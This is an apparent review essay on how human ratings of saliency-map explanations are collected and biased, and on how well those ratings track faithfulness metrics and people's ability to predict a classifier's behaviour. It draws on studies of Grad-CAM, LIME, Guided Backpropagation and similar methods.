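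The 54 online workers saw the predicted class and one map from each network, then rated on a five-step scale which network was more reliable. The researchers scored the answers +2 if VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, +1 if it was slightly more reliable, 0 if the two were equally reliable, and −1 or −2 if AlexNet was slightly or clearly more reliable. Each network was "model 1" about half of the time. The average score was +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the detailed Guided Backpropagation map by the smooth Grad-CAM map. The test did not include plain Grad-CAM.

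An important advantage of this design over an ordinary preference test is that it has a right answer. People who preferred VGG-16 were correct, and they could only have known it from the maps. The advantage of Guided Grad-CAM over Guided Backpropagation is less certain, because it is 0.27 points on a scale four points long and the paper doesn't report how much the answers varied. In a short version of the paper, the researchers say that people found VGG-16 "clearly more reliable" with Guided Grad-CAM, but +1.27 is closer to "slightly".

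The two methods differed more when workers had to name the object a visualisation was made for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation, which is worse than guessing between two options. So people could use Guided Backpropagation to pick out the better network even though they couldn't tell which object its maps were for. This suggests that they were partly judging the maps' general appearance. Maps from VGG-16 may simply look cleaner, and we can't tell from a single pair of networks whether that is related to accuracy.

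Zhao and Chan repeated the experiment with two object detectors that scored 36.6 and 42.3 on a similar measure. People found the better detector's map more reasonable in 38.2% of cases and the weaker one's in 28.6%. In the remaining third, they judged the maps to be of similar quality. Excluding these ties, people chose the better detector's map 57% of the time. This is a much weaker result than in the earlier experiment, although these two detectors were also closer in accuracy.

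### Highlights against examples

Jeyakumar and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, collecting 4,970 valid responses from 455 online workers. They compared six methods on four kinds of data: small photographs of ten kinds of object, tweets with a positive or negative mood, recordings of single spoken words, and heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG). For each kind of data, they trained a separate network and ran a separate survey with 6 to 15 questions.

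In each question, participants chose between maps from two randomly selected methods, with no option for a tie. They also had to say whether they agreed with the network's prediction, and the researchers removed people who got too many of these questions wrong or who answered too quickly to have read the question.

Five of the methods highlight parts of the input. Besides LIME, Grad-CAM++ and the input gradient, these were SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Anchor, which looks for parts of the input that are enough to fix the prediction. The sixth, ExMatchina, highlights nothing. It shows the training examples that the network treats as most similar to the input. If a and b are the lists of activations in the last convolutional layer for the input and for a training example, their similarity is

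cos(a, b) = Σ a_i·b_i / (√Σ a_i² · √Σ b_i²)

and the examples with the highest values become the explanation. The table gives each method's win rate with its 95% confidence interval. A dash means that the researchers did not use the method for that kind of data, because adapting it would have been difficult and might have shown it in a poor light.

| Data | ExMatchina (examples) | Grad-CAM++ | LIME | Input gradient | Anchor | SHAP |
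|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 89.6 ± 2.6% | 50.8 ± 4.5% | 47.7 ± 4.5% | 39.4 ± 4.3% | 38.9 ± 4.3% | 33.7 ± 4.3% |
| Tweets | 43.7 ± 3.9% | – | 70.4 ± 3.6% | – | 25.8 ± 3.5% | 59.9 ± 3.8% |
| Speech | 70.9 ± 4.7% | 48.1 ± 5.3% | – | 46.1 ± 5.1% | – | 34.7 ± 4.8% |
| Heartbeats | 84.8 ± 2.5% | 42.0 ± 3.5% | – | 40.4 ± 3.5% | – | 32.8 ± 3.3% |

For photographs, the examples almost always won. Among the highlighting methods, the order of Grad-CAM++ and LIME is uncertain because their intervals overlap, and so is the order of the input gradient, Anchor and SHAP. Grad-CAM++'s win rate of 50.8% understates how well it did against the other highlighting methods, because a fifth of its contests were against the examples.

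The examples probably did so well because they are easy to agree with. Jeyakumar and colleagues report that the nearest training photographs usually showed the predicted kind of object at a similar position and size. When the network correctly labels a photograph "ship", other pictures of ships seem like a convincing reason for the label. But they don't show which part of the photograph the network used, and a network that recognised ships by the surrounding water could produce much the same examples.

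For tweets, the order was reversed. The nearest training tweets often seemed unrelated to the input, while LIME coloured individual words in a way that matched people's intuition. The researchers also used LIME's own display unchanged, including the predicted probabilities, so its 70.4% partly reflects what people thought of the display. For photographs, LIME and Anchor were also at a disadvantage because they needed a lot of tuning and gave different explanations when the researchers reran them on the same input.

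Jeyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of quality. They write that the results show which methods appeal most to people who may know nothing about machine learning, not that any method is "inherently superior".

### Better, more trustworthy, or closer to the object?

These studies all count votes, but the voters answered different questions. An example from Jeyakumar and colleagues shows how much this matters. A network has labelled a photograph "airplane", and the highlighting methods mark the sky. Suppose the network did rely on the sky, so this map is accurate, and a rival map marks the airplane, which the network ignored.

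Raters asked "Which is the better explanation?" have to decide for themselves what "better" means. A rater who wants to know what the network did should choose the map that highlights the sky, but cannot tell that this map is the accurate one. Raters who want a good reason for calling the object an airplane will choose the map that highlights the airplane. Jeyakumar and colleagues believe that many people chose for this second reason. They call it an "ironic downside" of highlighting methods that showing what matters to the model can make people like the methods less.

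Raters asked "Which makes you trust the system more?" have even more reason to choose the airplane map, because the accurate map gives them a good reason to distrust the network. But more trust is not always desirable, as the LEGO study shows. Its network was right about whether a type of brick was present 84.71% of the time. No photograph contained more than 10 of the 85 types, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right at least 88% of the time. Cian and colleagues had deliberately trained the network to avoid missing bricks, which leads to false alarms, but they also found that it sometimes relied on the background and had trouble telling bricks apart. The explanation that makes people trust this network more isn't obviously the better one.

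Raters asked "Which map best describes the object?" will choose the map that highlights the airplane, whatever the network used. The Grad-CAM++ test used roughly this wording, and Wang and colleagues also had raters choose the best visual explanation "of the object in the image". Both studies present their results as evidence of trust, but what they measured is closer to how well a map locates the object, which the pointing game measures without raters.

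Some evidence suggests that people treat these questions differently. In *HIVE*, participants saw a prediction with its Grad-CAM map and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Their confidence barely correlated with how well the map located the object. How well a map locates the object may therefore matter a great deal when the question mentions the object and very little otherwise, although no study has asked the same people both questions about the same maps.

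Baumhauer and colleagues used another wording. They told participants that two systems had made the same decision and were showing which parts of the image they had based it on, then asked, "Which system behaves more reasonably?" Participants were therefore meant to take both maps as accurate and judge the networks. That makes sense when the networks differ, as in Selvaraju and colleagues' test. If one network relies on the airplane and the other on the sky, the first is probably more reliable, and people are right to prefer it. But when the maps come from two methods explaining the same network, the same preference can lead people to choose the less accurate map.

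### A price in accuracy

Votes show which option people prefer but not how much they care. At the end of the *HIVE* studies, which involved 950 people in 19 groups, the researchers measured this by asking participants to imagine choosing between the model they had just seen, with its explanations, and another model without any. Participants entered the lowest accuracy at which they would switch to the model without explanations. The difference between that accuracy and the first model's is how much accuracy they would give up to keep the explanations.

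| Situation | Extra accuracy needed to give up explanations |
|---|---|
| Low risk, such as recognising bird species | 6.2 points |
| Medium risk, such as automatic grocery checkout | 8.2 points |
| High risk, such as autonomous driving | 10.9 points |

If the model with explanations is right 80% of the time, for example, the average participant would give it up for a model without explanations that is right 86.2% of the time when classifying birds, but would want 90.9% in a self-driving car. These numbers are easier to interpret than a win rate because they do not depend on which other maps were on the screen. But the choices were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by asking for high accuracy, and the question was worded as if they would need convincing to give up explanations.

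The averages also cover all four methods in the study, two of which explain predictions with typical parts of training images, so they don't measure how much people value saliency maps alone. People valued the explanations far more than their own results justified. When participants had to use them to pick the correct one of four predictions, they did better than chance on photographs that the network had classified correctly. When the network was wrong, their success rate with Grad-CAM was between 26% and 30%, compared with 25% for guessing.

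## What moves a numeric quality score up or down?

Raters can give every map a low quality score, which they can't do in a preference test. To score a map, each rater needs an idea of what a 3 or an 8 looks like. Most researchers leave this to the rater, so the score depends on much besides the map.

### One number, an average or a questionnaire

In the simplest format, each rater gives each map a single number. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, used it to test a new way of training vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Besides rewarding the model for correct answers, they rewarded it when its saliency map concentrated on the relevant part of the picture, which people had marked with a box:

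reward for the map = saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole picture

Twelve volunteers scored ten examples on a scale of 1 to 5. The original model averaged 3.6 and the retrained model 4.5, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

Gong and colleagues defined a good map as one that is visually coherent, relevant to the question, and related to the model's reasoning and answer. The volunteers clearly preferred the new maps, but we can't tell which of these qualities drove the preference because a single score combines them all. Higher marks for relevance were also predictable, because the training had rewarded almost the same thing. Ratings couldn't show whether the model had come to depend on the marked regions, so the researchers tested this by adding noise to the pictures. Noise in the relevant part of a picture hurt the retrained model more than the original one, and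 noise in the background hurt it less.

Engineers who test video quality have viewers grade each clip on five steps, from "bad" to "excellent", and average the grades into a mean opinion score (MOS). Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, did the same for saliency maps. If o(i,j,k) is the grade that rater j gives to method k's map of photograph i, and there are N raters, the score of that map is

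MOS(i,k) = (1/N) · Σ over j of o(i,j,k)

The researchers also adopted the strict viewing conditions of video tests. Their 31 participants were aged 18 to 29 and had all passed a test for red-green colour blindness. The participants graded 900 maps, made by three methods for 300 photographs that the researchers had blurred, brightened, darkened or overlaid with noise. Each map stayed on screen for 20 seconds, followed by five seconds of plain grey, and the task took each person more than five hours. The researchers then excluded two people whose average grades were unusually far from those of their group.

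The methods were Grad-CAM, FEM, which marks unusually strong activations in the last convolutional layer, and MLFEM, which does this for all convolutional layers.

| Photographs | Grad-CAM | FEM | MLFEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 2.92 | 2.94 | 3.24 |
| Misclassified | 2.09 | 1.96 | 1.93 |

A wrong classification lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.3 points, far more than any change of method did, and MLFEM went from first place to last. The instructions may explain part of this. Raters saw the true label and the prediction, and Yu and colleagues had told them to rate a map of a misclassified photograph as good if it highlighted pixels outside the true object and bad if it highlighted the object itself. An accurate map of the striped bobcat that a network misclassified as a tiger would highlight the animal's stripes, so these rules would count it as bad. Shared rules make the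 grades easier to interpret, but these assume that a network misclassifies a photograph only because it relied on pixels outside the object.

Yu and colleagues also compared the MOS with two computed metrics. The insertion metric reveals the most highlighted pixels first and records how the network's score for the class rises, with a larger area under the curve counting as better. The deletion metric masks those pixels first, and a smaller area is better because the score should fall quickly. The rank correlation with the MOS was 0.61 for insertion and 0.44 for deletion. The researchers describe both correlations as positive but limited, but for deletion a positive correlation means that the maps people liked better tended to do worse. Differences between the photographs may explain this. When a network is confident about a photograph, its score stays high for longer, which enlarges both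 areas. Confident classifications are also more often correct, and raters reward correct classifications.

### What several items add

A questionnaire replaces the single number with several statements about the same explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, wrote one with eight items, the explanation satisfaction scale. On five steps, people say how far they agree that they understand from the explanation how the system works, and that the explanation

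- is satisfying;
- has sufficient detail;
- seems complete;
- tells them how to use the system;
- is useful to their goals;
- shows them how accurate the system is;
- lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to.

With several items, a rater's random slips partly cancel out. If the average correlation between items is r, the reliability of the total of k items, known as Cronbach's alpha, is roughly

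α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86. For eight items this implies an r of about 0.43, which is also roughly the reliability of one item alone, so the other seven would double it. (The paper gives the average correlation as 0.71, but alpha would then be about 0.95, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.)

Separate items can also show where an explanation falls short. A map could score high for being satisfying and low for showing when to trust the classifier. But people may not separate the items so neatly. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) studied a different kind of explanation, which describes how an input would have to change for the outcome to change. Across 30 such scenarios, average ratings for feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust mostly rose and fell together.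 Good explanations may be good in every respect, or people may answer each item from one overall impression. If they answer from one impression, a liking for smooth maps would raise all eight answers at once, and alpha would be high despite the bias.

There is little evidence that the satisfaction scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues tested this with eight volunteers and short texts on subjects such as how cruise control works. Good texts averaged 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Eight five-point items can total at most 40, so the 42.75 must come from a longer version of the scale or be a misprint. Later questionnaires have similar problems. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), the only validation of the ten-item System Causability Scale is a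 small pilot study in medicine.

The scale also doesn't fit saliency maps well. Hoffman and colleagues meant it for people who have already worked with a system, and they recommend measuring performance separately. Someone who has seen one heat map for 20 seconds can hardly know how accurate the classifier is. They also dropped a ninth item, "contains irrelevant details", because many of the 35 specialists who reviewed the draft found it confusing. In a saliency map study, that item would have covered highlighted background.

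### What 200 raters rewarded

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) measured how scores relate to what a map highlights. They made Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and recruited 200 online workers. Each worker scored 14 maps from 1 to 10, with the first four used for practice and to check attention. The instructions explained that the heat maps show which parts of the image the AI used, but workers rated "how good" the AI is at explaining the object in the image.

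The researchers compared the scores with two kinds of reference map. For an attention map, ten other people had marked the areas that best explain the object, and a pixel's value depended on how many of them had marked it. An object outline simply gives every pixel of the animal the same value. With all values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the error of a saliency map s against a reference g with n pixels is

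error = (1/n) · Σ over pixels p of |s(p) − g(p)|

and 1 − error measures their agreement. Workers' scores had a correlation of 0.428 with agreement with the attention maps, and 0.268 with agreement with the outlines. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the variation in scores that each reference accounts for, which is 18% and 7%. The attention maps probably did better because people who mark animals favour the face. A map that covers a cat's face but not its tail loses a lot against the outline and little in a rater's eyes. Even so, more than four fifths of the variation had other causes.

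No worker rated any map below 3, although several maps had an agreement below 0.3 with both references. Those maps highlighted only one animal in photographs that showed more than one. Mohseni and colleagues suspect that workers weren't paying close attention. But highlighting one cat is enough if the question is how well the AI explains "cat", and a network may well need only one cat to recognize the class.

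Workers also penalized missed parts of the animal more than highlighted background. When the researchers fitted straight lines to scores and error, the slope was −0.306 for photographs with large missed areas and −0.121 for those with a lot of highlighted background. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the slope also depends on how much each kind of error varies, and the animals were smaller in several of the photographs with highlighted background. The result is still believable, because *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* reached the same conclusion with a different design. Participants in that study saw nine versions of a map and selected every version that captured the object well. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine when the map spilled over the edges of the object and 2.41 when it covered too little of it.

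To test the effect of visual style, Mohseni and colleagues had additional workers score LIME's blocky maps of the same photographs, made for the same classifier. Over most of the range, LIME maps got lower scores than Grad-CAM maps with the same error. If the fitted scores run from 0 to 1, as seems likely from the numbers, an error of 0.6 corresponds to a score of about 0.57 for Grad-CAM and 0.44 for LIME, a difference of more than one point on the ten-point scale.

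### Biases or reasonable standards?

Mohseni and colleagues call these patterns biases, which implies that scores should follow the attention maps. But the attention maps also record people's opinions, and the researchers say the maps don't measure whether an explanation matches the network. When the scores and attention maps disagree, people have answered differently when scoring a saliency map than when marking a photograph, and neither answer measures what the network does.

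It is reasonable to forgive highlighted background if the map only has to show which object a label refers to. In that case, a little extra carpet around the cat does no harm, but a missing head is a defect. Someone checking a classifier needs to notice highlighted background, such as the snow behind the husky.

The gap between LIME's and Grad-CAM's scores is harder to justify by the content of the maps, since their measured error was the same. However, average error may hide differences that people care about. A smooth map fades out gradually, so an ear at its edge still gets some colour, while a block either includes the ear or leaves it out. Workers may also have found LIME's patchwork harder to read. That would be a fair criticism of the display, which LIME's developers could address by drawing the same values differently, but a poor reason to prefer Grad-CAM's account of the network.

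### Scores and the rater's own expectations

Mohseni and colleagues compared scores with regions that other people had marked. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) collected both from the same people in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*. They studied blurred photographs, such as those from cameras that blur images for privacy. Blur can move a network's Grad-CAM map off the object, so they trained a network whose map of a blurred photograph stays close to the ordinary network's map of the sharp version.

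In the first of two user studies, 32 people judged ten photographs. They saw each photograph in its sharp version with the correct label, and clicked the most important cells of a 5 × 5 grid before seeing any maps, so they couldn't copy the regions from one. They then saw three maps side by side and rated how well each represented the label, from one to ten stars. The researchers averaged each map over the same 25 cells and calculated its correlation with the person's selection. The table shows the results for blurred photographs, with ranges that cover weak and strong blur.

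| Map | Match with the person's own cells, relative to the first map | Average stars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, sharp photograph | 100% | 7.83 |
| New network, blurred photograph | 69–79% | 6.00–7.21 |
| Ordinary network, blurred photograph | 21–44% | 3.05–4.98 |

The star ratings followed the match closely, so they were far from arbitrary. In their written reasons, people mentioned criteria that concern the picture rather than the network: whether a map covered the main object and its distinctive parts, avoided other objects, was too wide or too narrow, and had the right shape. One person objected that a map of a golf ball was "almost a vertical red spot".

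The star rating that Zhang and colleagues call "truthfulness" measures plausibility. The lowest rating went to the ordinary network's map of the blurred photograph, although they acknowledge that this map shows what was important to that network's output for that photograph. The highest went to a map that explains how the network responded to a different, sharper picture. The ranking is therefore reversed for anyone who wants to know why the ordinary network gave the blurred photograph its label.

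In the second study, 155 people rated a map after seeing a blurred photograph, then rated the same map again after seeing the sharp version. With weak blur, the new network's maps averaged 7.7 stars and the ordinary network's 5.6 before people saw the sharp photograph, and the gap was slightly wider afterwards. One participant complained that a map "was focused on the wrong thing", but changed his mind when he recognised a dog in the sharp photograph. The score for the same map can therefore change with what a person can make out in the photograph.

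### The same values, drawn differently

A saliency map is a grid of numbers that can be drawn in different ways. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, 90 people in three groups of 30 judged Grad-CAM maps of the same photographs. One group saw heat maps, another saw contour lines, and the third saw masks that show only the pixels above a threshold. Each question included nine versions of the same display with different settings, such as nine different thresholds.

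The researchers measured how well a map fits an object by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. When this measure rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.85 more of the nine versions with contour lines, 0.80 more with heat maps, and 0.44 more with masks. Colours and lines let people discount the faint parts of a map, whereas a mask makes a pixel just above the threshold look as important as the strongest one. For the same reason, when maps spilled over the object, people accepted more versions with contours (4.24) or heat maps (3.90) than with masks (2.63).

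A heat map's colour scale has two adjustable limits. Values below the lower limit get the darkest colour, and values above the upper limit get the brightest. The lower limit affected people's judgements more. Raising it shrinks the visible area, which makes a map that spills over the object look better, while lowering it helps a map that covers too little. A researcher could therefore raise a method's score by adjusting the colour scale, without changing the method.

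Text allows a more direct test of whether people read the colours correctly, because each word has only one value. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with the words shaded in red. For one word in each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. There was in fact no model, and the shades were random, so the colour was the only real information. It had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but it wasn't the only influence:

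- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters, probably because the coloured area is larger.
- The same shade seemed less important in a longer sentence, or when other words in the sentence were darker.
- Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important, which suggests that workers mixed in their own reading of the review.
- Ratings crept upwards over the 150 sentences.

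A word's position in the sentence made no difference in English, but it did when Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. Capital letters and grammatical role also made a difference in the repeat study. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) confirmed the effects of word length, order of presentation, capital letters and grammatical role on Wikipedia texts, with both random shades and real SHAP values.

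The workers' comments show how this happens. One counted four shades of red and gave a word a 3 because it had the third darkest. Another gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter, even though its colour marked it as important. These workers were judging only what the explanation showed, not whether it was good. If people misread the shade of a single word, they may also misread a heat map with thousands of pixels, and so score a somewhat different map from the one the method produced.

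### A remedy for each influence

The influences fall into five groups, each with its own remedy.

| Source of influence | What can move the score | Design remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the map | Missed parts of the object, highlighted background, coverage of the face | Measure missed parts and highlighted background separately, and compare methods at similar levels of both |
| Display | Blocks or smooth shapes, masks or colours, limits of the colour scale | Draw every method's values in one style with limits fixed in advance, then repeat with a second style |
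| Object shown | Several objects, small objects, blur, a wrong classification | Use the same photographs for all methods, and report correct and wrong classifications separately |
| Rater | Strictness, changing standards, expectations about the object | Have every rater score every method in random order, and record which regions they expect beforehand |
| Instructions | "Explain the object" or "show what the AI used", rules for wrong classifications | Ask about one quality at a time, publish the exact wording, and give some raters an alternative wording |

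If LIME's users will always see its patchwork, a score for a version smoothed to fit a common style reveals little about the product. Researchers should therefore keep the original displays when comparing complete tools and redraw the maps when comparing algorithms. For text, Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length, and that adjusting the colours to offset predicted misreadings reduced the drift over time. Nobody has shown that equivalent corrections work for photographs.

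Raters also need something to compare a map with. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* first tried showing one version at a time, but answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order, so it switched to a grid of nine. A study that needs separate scores can start with practice maps that range from very good to very bad, so that people settle on a standard before the scores count.

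Differences in strictness are easier to deal with. Suppose that a score is the sum of an effect of the method, a_k, an effect of the photograph, b_i, an effect of the rater, c_j, and noise:

o(i,j,k) = a_k + b_i + c_j + noise

If every rater scores every method's map of every photograph, each method's average covers the same photographs and raters. Subtracting one average from another then cancels the photograph and rater effects, leaving the difference between the methods plus some noise. Yu and colleagues used such a design, so a strict rater did not bias the comparison, and there was little need to exclude raters just for having unusual averages.

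The workers in the study by Mohseni and colleagues scored only ten maps each after the practice round, so the researchers subtracted each worker's average before calculating the correlations. This removes differences in how strictly workers score, but it doesn't work for comparing methods when one group sees only LIME and another only Grad-CAM, because it would also remove the difference between the methods.

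The formula also assumes that a method gains or loses the same amount on every photograph. The MOS results contradict this. MLFEM beat Grad-CAM by 0.32 points on correctly classified photographs and lost to it by 0.17 on misclassified ones. The winner of a combined average would therefore depend on how many misclassified photographs the researchers included. MLFEM would win if they made up less than about two thirds of the test, and Grad-CAM would win if they made up more.

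## Do highly rated maps describe the model better or help people more?

A high rating might mean that a map is more faithful to the network or more useful to the people who see it. An explanation can be faithful and still useless. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* gives the extreme example of a list of all a classifier's parameters, which is complete but far too complex for anyone to learn from. To test both possibilities, researchers need ratings, objective user tests and computed metrics for the same maps, and few have collected all three.

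### One study with all three measures

The most complete comparison is *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025). Each participant saw maps from only one of three methods: Grad-CAM, LIME, or Guided Backpropagation, which mostly traces edges. The participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and about half had no experience with saliency maps. The analysis covers 166 people.

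Each participant completed 12 rounds, each on a different ImageNet class. In a round, they saw three photographs of the class with their maps. They estimated what percentage of the class's photographs a ResNet-50 classifier gets right, then predicted whether it would get each of six more photographs right. After the last round, they answered questions on five-point scales. These were the eight-item explanation satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues, three items on trust in the maps, three on trust in the classifier, and ten on how trustworthy the classifier seemed.

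| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Trustworthiness of the classifier | 3.74 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

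The differences in the four ratings are not statistically significant. In the objective tests, the Grad-CAM group estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than both other groups. It also made significantly fewer wrong predictions on single photographs than the LIME group. It made fewer than the Guided Backpropagation group too, but that difference could be due to chance. No group did well, since tossing a coin would give 50% wrong predictions.

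Grad-CAM's advantage may also come from how the maps were displayed. Kares and colleagues used each method's customary style, so the Grad-CAM colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's patches lay over a faint one, and the Guided Backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. The original photograph was always just above the map, but only the Grad-CAM group could see at a glance which part of the animal or object a bright area covered.

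### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The confidence intervals are too wide to show that people were equally satisfied with all three methods. LIME's satisfaction score was 0.11 points below Grad-CAM's, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.11, so the data are consistent with Grad-CAM users being a third of a point more satisfied or LIME users being slightly more satisfied. For Guided Backpropagation, the interval runs from −0.30 to +0.17. Both intervals include differences larger than the gap between the best and worst of the nine methods that Samuel and colleagues compared.

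To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers have to set a margin beforehand, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then find that the whole interval lies within it. Neither satisfaction comparison with Grad-CAM would pass with a margin of 0.2 points. Both would pass with a margin of 0.35, but the comparisons of trust in the classifier wouldn't, because their intervals reach −0.39 and +0.38.

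The study was also smaller than its own plan required. Kares and colleagues wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.175, where f is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of scores within a group. They calculated that this would take 174 people. For three equal groups, the usual formula gives

N ≈ 9.6 / f² = 9.6 / 0.175² ≈ 315

With 166 people, the chance of detecting such an effect was only about one in two.

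Average ratings of satisfaction and of the classifier's trustworthiness both put the methods in the same order as accuracy in both objective tests (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, LIME). Two unrelated rankings of three methods match one time in six, so this is hardly evidence for ratings. But the study shows only that the ratings failed to detect a difference that the tests did detect, not that people preferred the less useful maps.

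Ratings of saliency maps can be more sensitive than this. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, the 65 students rated maps from an ordinary network, a network trained on deliberately disturbed images, and a third with extra internal smoothing. Their ratings of sufficient information and of trust differed between all three networks, with p-values far below 0.001. Judging by the p-values, the main analysis treated about 850 ratings as independent, which exaggerates the certainty. Still, comparing ratings from the same person removes differences in how strictly people rate, which the design with separate groups can't do. The maps also came from different networks rather than from different explanation methods applied to one network, so the result doesn't directly contradict the 2025 study.

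### Ratings and faithfulness

Kares and colleagues computed seven metrics for the maps that participants had seen. Two were insertion and deletion, which Yu and colleagues also used. Monotonicity measures how closely the saliency values follow the rise in probability as hidden pixels are revealed. Entropy and sparseness describe how concentrated a map is, and average sensitivity measures how much it changes when the photograph changes slightly. The energy pointing game measures how much of the saliency falls inside a box around the object.

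| Metric | Better value, according to the study | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | High | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Low | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | High | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Entropy | Low | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sparseness | Low | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Average sensitivity | Low | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Energy pointing game | High | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

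Guided Backpropagation won on four of the seven metrics, yet people were no more satisfied with it than with the other two methods. This doesn't count against the ratings, because the metrics aren't a dependable measure of faithfulness. Only the first three concern faithfulness, and they disagree, with Guided Backpropagation first on deletion and last on insertion. Entropy and sparseness are both supposed to measure conciseness, but they rank the methods in opposite orders, which suggests that the study interprets one of them backwards.

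Such scores can depend on the size and content of the masked patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, points out that they can also depend on whether the researcher follows the predicted class or the correct one. It notes that looking at maps can't establish faithfulness either. Earlier experiments found that maps from some saliency methods could be insensitive to the network's parameters, and a rater who sees a single map can't notice this.

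The grades in Yu and colleagues' study and the stars in Zhang and colleagues' study did not reliably indicate faithfulness either. A stronger test needs a network whose reliance on some part of the picture is known. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built such a test with saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed in it. The caption always named the right class for one network and was unreliable for another. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, every network's accuracy stayed high, so the networks must have been using the picture and not the caption.

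Fifty online workers saw four pictures at a time with maps made by Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. They rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and from 1 to 5 how confident they were. They correctly identified which was more important 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. The two types of map never both led them to the right answer. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

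The experiment can't show whether the maps were bad or the workers misread good ones, and the workers didn't rate the maps' quality. But many questionnaires that ask whether an explanation makes the system understandable measure something close to confidence, and in this experiment the workers' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they had understood.

### Can metrics predict usefulness instead?

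Even if user ratings are unreliable, the results so far give little support for choosing the most faithful method by computation instead.

*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) used saliency maps to decide which pixels of a face to reveal. The 62 online workers saw between 5% and 60% of the pixels, starting with those that a method marked as most important, and said whether the face was happy or angry. The methods were the input gradient, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's score backwards through its layers. Workers answered correctly most often with Guided Backpropagation and least often with the input gradient. The difference was clearest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The researchers also gave the same partly hidden faces to the network,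 but ranking the methods by its accuracy gave no stable order.

Guided Backpropagation also had a drawback, because workers who saw the pixels it selected tended to make the same mistakes as the network more often. Biessmann and Refiano treat this as harmful deference to the algorithm, but the interface they describe contained only the face and the answer buttons, so workers had no prediction to defer to. If the visible pixels alone lead a person to the network's wrong answer, the map may be showing quite faithfully what misled the network.

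*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* tested six saliency methods by asking participants to predict the outputs of three networks: one that tells huskies from wolves by their background, one that separates two families of leaves, and one that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over three test sessions for some of the methods.

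| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Input gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM was the best method for exposing the reliance on background, while the input gradient hardly helped. For leaves, the input gradient was among the best methods. For foxes, no method improved on having no explanation, perhaps because a map shows which region the network used but not which detail of an ear or snout. The deletion metric didn't predict these results. If anything, methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful.

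These results also suggest that a single rating for a method can't match its usefulness everywhere, because usefulness depends on the task. The study collected no ratings, but if people had given Grad-CAM the highest average, choosing it on that basis would have been right for the wolves and wrong for the foxes. The choice would have mattered little for the leaves, where several methods were about equally good.

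Kares and colleagues tested whether metrics were related to usefulness for each class. In the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation groups, people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps stayed inside the object's box. An energy pointing game score 0.1 higher was associated with an error about 1.4 to 1.8 points smaller. Better deletion scores were associated with smaller errors in two groups, but better insertion scores were associated with larger errors in the LIME group, as were better monotonicity scores in the Guided Backpropagation group.

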